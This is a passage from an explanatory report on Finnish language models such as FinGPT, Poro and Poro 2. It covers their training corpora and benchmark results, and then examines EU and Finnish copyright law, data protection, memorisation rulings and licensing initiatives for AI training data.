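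The score also measures reasoning more than command of Finnish. Llama 33B, which Meta trained mostly on English, beat FinGPT on FIN-bench too. Luukkonen and colleagues therefore had the models write texts from Finnish news headlines and thesis titles, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two texts. It almost never chose Llama's Finnish over Poro's. But it chose the largest FinGPT model over Poro for 53 percent of the news texts and 50 percent of the academic ones, and Poro for only about 34 and 40 percent. The rest were ties.

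The developers describe FinGPT and Poro as roughly equal, which seems to overrate Poro slightly. FinGPT was trained only on Finnish, and its data also included the library's e-books and newspaper pages. Either difference could explain why it wrote so well.

### Poro 2 and the move to web text

Poro 2 appeared in June 2025 and uses no corpora from the Language Bank in its pretraining. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) explain how they further trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on LUMI, much as TurkuNLP had done with BLOOM. They used 165 billion tokens, of which 30 percent were Finnish, 30 percent English, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. All the Finnish came from FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages in many languages.

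The developers chose FineWeb2 after training test models on three such collections. The largest, HPLT v2, gave the weakest results in Finnish. Training on the Finnish text two or three times did not reliably help, and it made the model's English worse. The developers did not test Suomi24 or Yle, and they give no legal reason for this. They say only that collecting and cleaning data is difficult and that they concentrated on existing multilingual datasets. FineWeb2 alone has about 50 billion tokens of Finnish, as counted by Llama's tokenizer, and developers can download it without applying for access.

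The method raised the smaller model's average score on Finnish tests from 39 to 50 percent. The larger model's score rose from 60 to 64 percent, but it became worse at programming.

The developers used synthetic text only after pretraining, to teach the Poro 2 models to follow instructions. They translated English prompts into Finnish and had another Llama model answer them, which produced 650,000 Finnish examples. One set of Finnish conversations written by volunteers had only about 100. The developers used the original Poro to translate the prompts, so the Language Bank's corpora may have had a slight, indirect influence on Poro 2.

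A later version, Poro 2 Long, can handle 128,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000. Its additional Finnish training text came from educational PDF files, according to LumiOpen's *Llama Poro 2 Long Base*. The training needed very long documents, but forum posts and news articles are mostly short.

Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) have since revised FIN-bench. In *FIN-bench-v2*, they checked whether scores on each task rose steadily during training, stood out from random variation and ranked models consistently. Six of the original eleven tasks failed, including arithmetic and misconceptions. The check used small models, so the tasks may work better for large ones, but the failures are a reason for caution about small differences between the older scores, such as the one between FinGPT's two largest models.

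On the new version, Google's Gemma 3 27B did best overall. Poro 2 70B was in the next group, and the chat version of Poro 34B usually came last of the four models compared. Gemma is a general multilingual model, so training specifically on Finnish no longer guarantees the best results in the language.

Kytöniemi and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their training text. This kind of experiment could show what the Language Bank's corpora add, but they compared only web collections and English text machine-translated into Finnish. The models trained on translated text scored highest, possibly because most of the test questions are also translations and share the same slightly unnatural style.

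TurkuNLP still uses the archive, however. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of small models that classify and search text instead of writing it. Suomi24 and Yle's news made up 12.6 percent of the Finnish training tokens, including repeats, almost the same as the Language Bank's share of FinGPT's training data. The developers used Suomi24 six times and Yle's news thirty times. They also added Yle's Swedish-language news, a corpus from the discussion site Ylilauta, and the Language Bank's version of literary classics from the National Library.

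For the final stage of training, Reunamo and colleagues tried a smaller selection of texts they judged to be of high quality, which kept Yle but left out Suomi24. STT was not in the training data at any stage. They do not explain why, but STT's licence had ended nine months before they published.

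## What copyright and data protection law allow

None of the Language Bank's licence labels mentions AI training, so developers also need to know what they may do without the rightholder's permission. Copyright gives rightholders control over copying, and a computer makes copies whenever it downloads, cleans or processes a text. EU Directive 2019/790 has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text or data to find patterns, trends and other information. Finland adopted both in section 13b of its Copyright Act, which the legal database Finlex publishes in English.

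### The two mining exceptions

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and heritage institutions, such as libraries and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining in scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Conditions | Lawful access to the text | Lawful access, and no reservation by the rightholder |
| Keeping copies | For research, including checking results | For mining only |
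| Contract terms against mining | No effect | Can reserve the right |

To qualify as a research organisation, an institution must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission, according to *Development of Large Language Models* (2025), an article on copyright for research institutions and libraries. An institution does not qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results, but it may work with companies and use their tools. The University of Turku clearly qualifies. Silo AI, the company that helped make Poro, would not qualify on its own.

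Lawful access can come from a licence, a subscription or an open website. Once a university has a corpus, an academic licence can't prohibit mining it for research. This may weaken the PLAN condition, which limits users to one research plan. A researcher could argue that the law allows them to mine the same corpus for a second study, and the rightholder could reply that the access was lawful only for the first.

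When a licence ends, lawful access normally ends too. After the licence for STT's full texts ended in 2025, researchers could no longer make new copies from the archive. It is less clear whether they had to delete the copies they already had. STT's terms required deletion, but the Act lets research organisations keep copies made for data mining to verify their results, and a contract can't remove that right. However, only people with lawful access may use those copies, and former licensees may no longer have that access.

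A company that relies on the general exception has to check whether the rightholder has reserved the right to mine the work. The copyright society Kopiosto advises that rightholders can do this in a work's terms of use. The NC condition might count as a reservation, but the Act requires an express one and the NC label doesn't mention mining.

Finnish law gives researchers more freedom than the government first proposed. LIBER's *The Fundamental Right to Education and Science* (2023) reports that parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found in October 2022 that the draft conflicted with the constitutional right to education and science. Parliament then allowed researchers to reuse copies made for text and data mining in further research, according to Alén-Savikko's *National measures for the transposition of the DSM Directive* (2023). The law took effect on 3 April 2023. TurkuNLP had already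 trained FinGPT by then, so it apparently had to rely on licences and the National Library's cooperation. Poro came later, when both exceptions applied.

Under the directive, an organisation may probably train several research models on a corpus it already holds. But its right to license or sell the corpus to other research organisations is doubtful, according to *Development of Large Language Models*. This is an obstacle for TurkuNLP, which hoped to share FinGPT's full training text through the Language Bank.

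### One news article in four steps

Suppose that Yle publishes a news article, which then appears in the academic version of its archive. That version forbids profit-making use.

1. Yle licenses the article to the Language Bank. Their agreement governs this step, and no exception is necessary. The article is almost certainly under copyright, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that an extract of eleven words can qualify.

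2. A university copies the article for research. The licence allows this, and so does the research exception. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied that exception to LAION, a non-profit association that had used a photographer's pictures in datasets for AI training, according to the law firm REVERA. A company copying the article for its own product would need the general exception, as well as a licence that gave it access.

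3. The university pretrains a model on the article. The dispute is whether "mining" includes teaching a model to write. *Development of Large Language Models* concludes that it mostly does, because the definition covers extracting information from text, and the EU's later AI Act also relies on the mining exceptions. On the other side, lawmakers drafted them before most people recognised what generative AI could do, and the Court of Justice interprets exceptions strictly.

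4. The university publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a company deploys them. Section 13b allows copying for mining, but not distribution to the public. If the weights contain no copy of the article, nobody is distributing it, and the company has never accepted Yle's licence. If they do contain one, the university is giving Yle's text to commercial users without permission. A company that trains the model further on the original article must rely on the general exception and respect any reservation.

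The third step is now before the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges that training involves copying (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He also found that the "three-step test", which bars exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightholders, gave no reason to read the general exception differently. But he considered the training questions inadmissible because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, so the judges may leave the matter open. He also described some of his views on such hypothetical questions as provisional, and his opinion does not bind the court.

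The AI Act adds duties at the fourth step. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect rights reservations, as Mattila explains in *Tekoälysääntelyn riskit, vastuut ja arvot luovan talouden turvana* (2026). The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts models intended only for scientific research, but a model released for anyone to use commercially hardly fits that description. *Tekoäly ja tekijänoikeus* (2024), a report by the Finnish technology expert group Pienryhmä II (Teknologia), advises researchers to record exactly what they train on, because whoever later builds a product from the model will have the disclosure duty.

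### Does a model inherit the terms of its data?

In *The Impact of Copyright and Personal Data Laws on the Creation*, Kelli, Tavast and colleagues (2020) argued that copyright in training data usually doesn't extend to the language model. They place language models between two easy cases. Copyright in a recorded phone call applies to a copy of the recording, but not to a fridge's voice interface trained on it. Krister Lindén, who directs the Language Bank, is one of the paper's eleven co-authors.

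Kelli and colleagues argue that copyright protects original expression, so a text's restrictions carry over to a model only if the model contains protected parts of the text. Models are built to capture how a language works in general, and mainly contain words, phrases and statistical patterns. Most are therefore new works, and their makers can choose the licence, though Kelli and colleagues add that this depends on the type of model.

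Countries differ in how they treat non-commercial conditions on training data. Charles University in Prague considers such a condition binding on any model trained on the data. Researchers in Estonia trained models on texts with various terms and released them under a licence that allows commercial use, reasoning that no text is recognisable in the models. Finnish practice, as described in 2020, is between the two. A model can have any licence if no substantial part of the training data can be reproduced from it, but an organisation may not use non-commercial data to make models commercially. On that reading, a university can train a model on Suomi24 and publish it freely. Poro is a harder case because a company took part in making it.

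The models of 2020 included word lists, numerical representations of words and early pretrained models such as BERT, which people used mainly to analyse text. Large generative models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Development of Large Language Models* acknowledges this but largely agrees with the 2020 argument. It considers open release lawful, even for commercial use, if the model itself contains no substantial part of a work, and would judge any copied output separately.

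A Munich court took a stricter view in *GEMA v OpenAI*. It held that song lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were copies, even if the models stored them only as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. The court found that the mining exception didn't protect OpenAI because it covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies. But it accepted that developers could use the exception to build a training corpus.

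*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, argues that the ruling stretches the meaning of copying too far. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the court for treating a selection of screenshots as proof of what the models contained.

The ruling doesn't bind Finnish courts, and it concerned lyrics, which are especially easy to memorise because popular songs appear on many websites. But the court considered much the same question as Kelli and colleagues, whether protected text remains in the model, and found that it did in a large model, so their "usually" is less reassuring than it was in 2020. Models could also memorise news, because they memorise text more readily when they process it repeatedly, and FinGPT processed each STT and Yle article about sixteen times. Developers could measure the risk by giving the model the openings of many articles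 and counting how often it continues them word for word.

Archives may also have a database right, which protects the investment in a collection for fifteen years. Kelli and colleagues warn that extracting even a small part of a collection can infringe this right if that part was costly to obtain. *Development of Large Language Models* considers it unlikely that a trained model would contain enough of a collection to infringe the right.

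### Personal data in forum posts

The text and data mining exceptions remove a copyright obstacle but do not permit the processing of personal data. Kelli and colleagues accept that a model may contain a name or an email address, and that the GDPR then applies to the model. A research project can process such data on the ground that research is in the public interest, but that ground may not cover a model that anyone can use commercially.

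Kelli and colleagues propose four ways to deal with personal data, mainly in speech. Developers can ask for consent, alter the voices, argue that nobody can identify the speakers, or claim a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to the speakers. For a forum such as Suomi24, consent is unrealistic, since someone would have to trace the people behind twenty years of posts. The equivalent of altering a voice is to remove personal details before training. FinGPT's developers tried this, but their masking rules could catch only part of the personal data. Kelli and colleagues consider the other two options legally risky. The Munich ruling makes it harder to argue that a model contains no personal data, because if memorised lyrics count as a copy, a memorised address could count as personal data.

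Suppose a woman asks for a 2009 post about her divorce to be removed. The GDPR lets people request erasure, but a research project can refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one post from billions of words would hardly do either. The Language Bank could publish a corrected corpus, and developers could use it for their next model. Its commercial licence for speech recordings already allows for corrected versions.

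Removing the post from an existing model is much harder because no single parameter contains it. If tests show that the model reproduces the post, the developer can retrain the model at considerable cost or block the text in its own service. Neither measure affects copies of the weights that others have already downloaded. A company that runs one of those copies would probably have to handle the request itself, as a data controller.

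### What the parties want

Kopiosto represents Finnish authors, publishers and other rightholders. In June 2025 it added AI training to the mandate that rightholders sign. On behalf of those who accept it, Kopiosto can take action against unauthorised training and commercial data mining. It can also license these uses if its member organisations decide to, and rightholders can exclude their own works.

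Since 1 January 2026, organisations have been able to get a permit from Kopiosto to copy individual works for fine-tuning, or further training, a model that only their own staff use. The terms, *Sisäisen tekoälyohjelman hienosäätämisen lupaehdot* ("Permit terms for fine-tuning an internal AI program"), do not allow them to scrape the web, use datasets that others compiled or release the model to outsiders. The permit also excludes paywalled newspapers, the collections of heritage institutions and forum posts by private people. It is therefore no use for pretraining a model like Poro, and it doesn't cover the Language Bank's corpora even for internal fine-tuning. An organisation needs the permit for as long as it uses the model, whereas companies that license the Language Bank's speech recordings can keep the models they make.

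The Finnish education ministry has been consulting on AI and copyright through its copyright council, Tekijänoikeusasioiden neuvottelukunta. Three groups, on creative work, technology and law, presented their final reports on 2 June 2026. The law group described the best and worst outcomes for each side, according to the council's meeting slides, *Tekijänoikeusasioiden neuvottelukunnan kokous* (2026).

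| Side | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and organisations that use AI | Permissive collection of training text, especially for small languages | Unrealistic licensing that restricts development |
| Research and heritage organisations | A right to mine texts and publish the results openly | Copyright societies decide what researchers may study |
| Rightholders | Full transparency, a working licence market and fair pay | Exceptions so broad that reservations lose their effect |

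Research and heritage organisations fear that courts will treat models as copies of their training data, and that researchers will need a licence to train, publish or even prompt a model. Rightholders want courts to presume that a developer used a work if the developer discloses too little about its training data. The two sides disagree most about the route that FinGPT and Poro took, from research data to a commercially usable model. Pienryhmä II (Teknologia) had already said in 2024 that anyone using a research model commercially must consider the reservations and terms attached to the original training texts. This is stricter than the view of Kelli and colleagues.

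The National Library led the technology group in 2026 with Yle and the media company Sanoma. The group called for rules that distinguish clearly between research and commercial use, and for developers to secure lawful access before training. But it concentrated on further training of existing models and left the legality of pretraining to the EU and international bodies. The library's own AI principles, from December 2025, are more general. According to Japan's National Diet Library, they commit it to using AI carefully and openly.

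By June the council's groups had produced recommendations and scenarios but no draft law. The next steps were to publish a final report and invite written comments, with more work planned for the autumn.

### What protected text adds

Norway has tested how much copyright-protected text improves a language model, which FinGPT's developers did not do for Finnish. In 2024 the government commissioned the National Library of Norway and research groups at NTNU and the University of Oslo to carry out the Mímir project. They compared the language of models trained with and without protected Norwegian material such as newspapers and books. The models trained with this material produced better language, according to *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025) by Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet).

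The government wanted evidence for possible agreements to pay rightholders for such use, and work on principles for these agreements had begun by March 2025. The result supports the researchers who want national collections used in Finnish models, but it also helps rightholders argue that their texts have a measurable value. It doesn't show how much the Language Bank's corpora would add, because most of the text that developers took from them is forum discussion.

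### Licences and shared markets

Finnish law already provides for licensing large collections through extended collective licences, which let an organisation that represents many authors also license works by authors it doesn't represent. The Copyright Act allows such licences for scientific research, for use by archives and libraries, and for works no longer on sale, although authors can generally opt out. None of these provisions mentions model training, and the one for works no longer on sale excludes use for commercial gain. A licence for open weights would have to specify what companies may do with them. Research organisations also worry that a rigid licence would still bind them when a project changes direction.

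The European Language Data Space is an EU-backed platform where owners of text and speech can find developers, agree on terms and sell access. The EU's support began in early 2023, and Finland hosted the first national workshop in April 2024, with speakers from Kopiosto, Silo AI and City Digital Group, which holds the rights to Suomi24. The Language Bank of Finland joined the pilot phase at the end of 2024. The platform may make it easier to find a seller, but sellers can't license rights they don't hold, such as a freelancer's or a forum user's.

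ALT-EDIC, an alliance of EU member states founded in early 2024, aims to develop European language models. Finland joined as an observer and later that year became a full member for three years. The Ministry of Transport and Communications represents Finland in the alliance, while the education ministry runs the copyright consultation.

The University of Helsinki and ASTIN, a Nordic working group on language technology, organised a conference in Helsinki on 10–11 November 2026. According to Kielipankki's *Språkteknologi och AI i Norden 2026* (2026), its themes were large models for small languages, data and the legal obstacles to using them, the quality of models in practice, and Nordic cooperation. The organisers suggested that the Nordic countries could build large models together for their majority languages. Minority languages often have too little text for this and need other methods.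 The programme included a talk by Johanna Lilja of the National Library of Finland on the library's experience with language models. It also included a talk by Javier de la Rosa of Norway's National Library, who had presented Mímir's results at a Language Bank workshop the year before.
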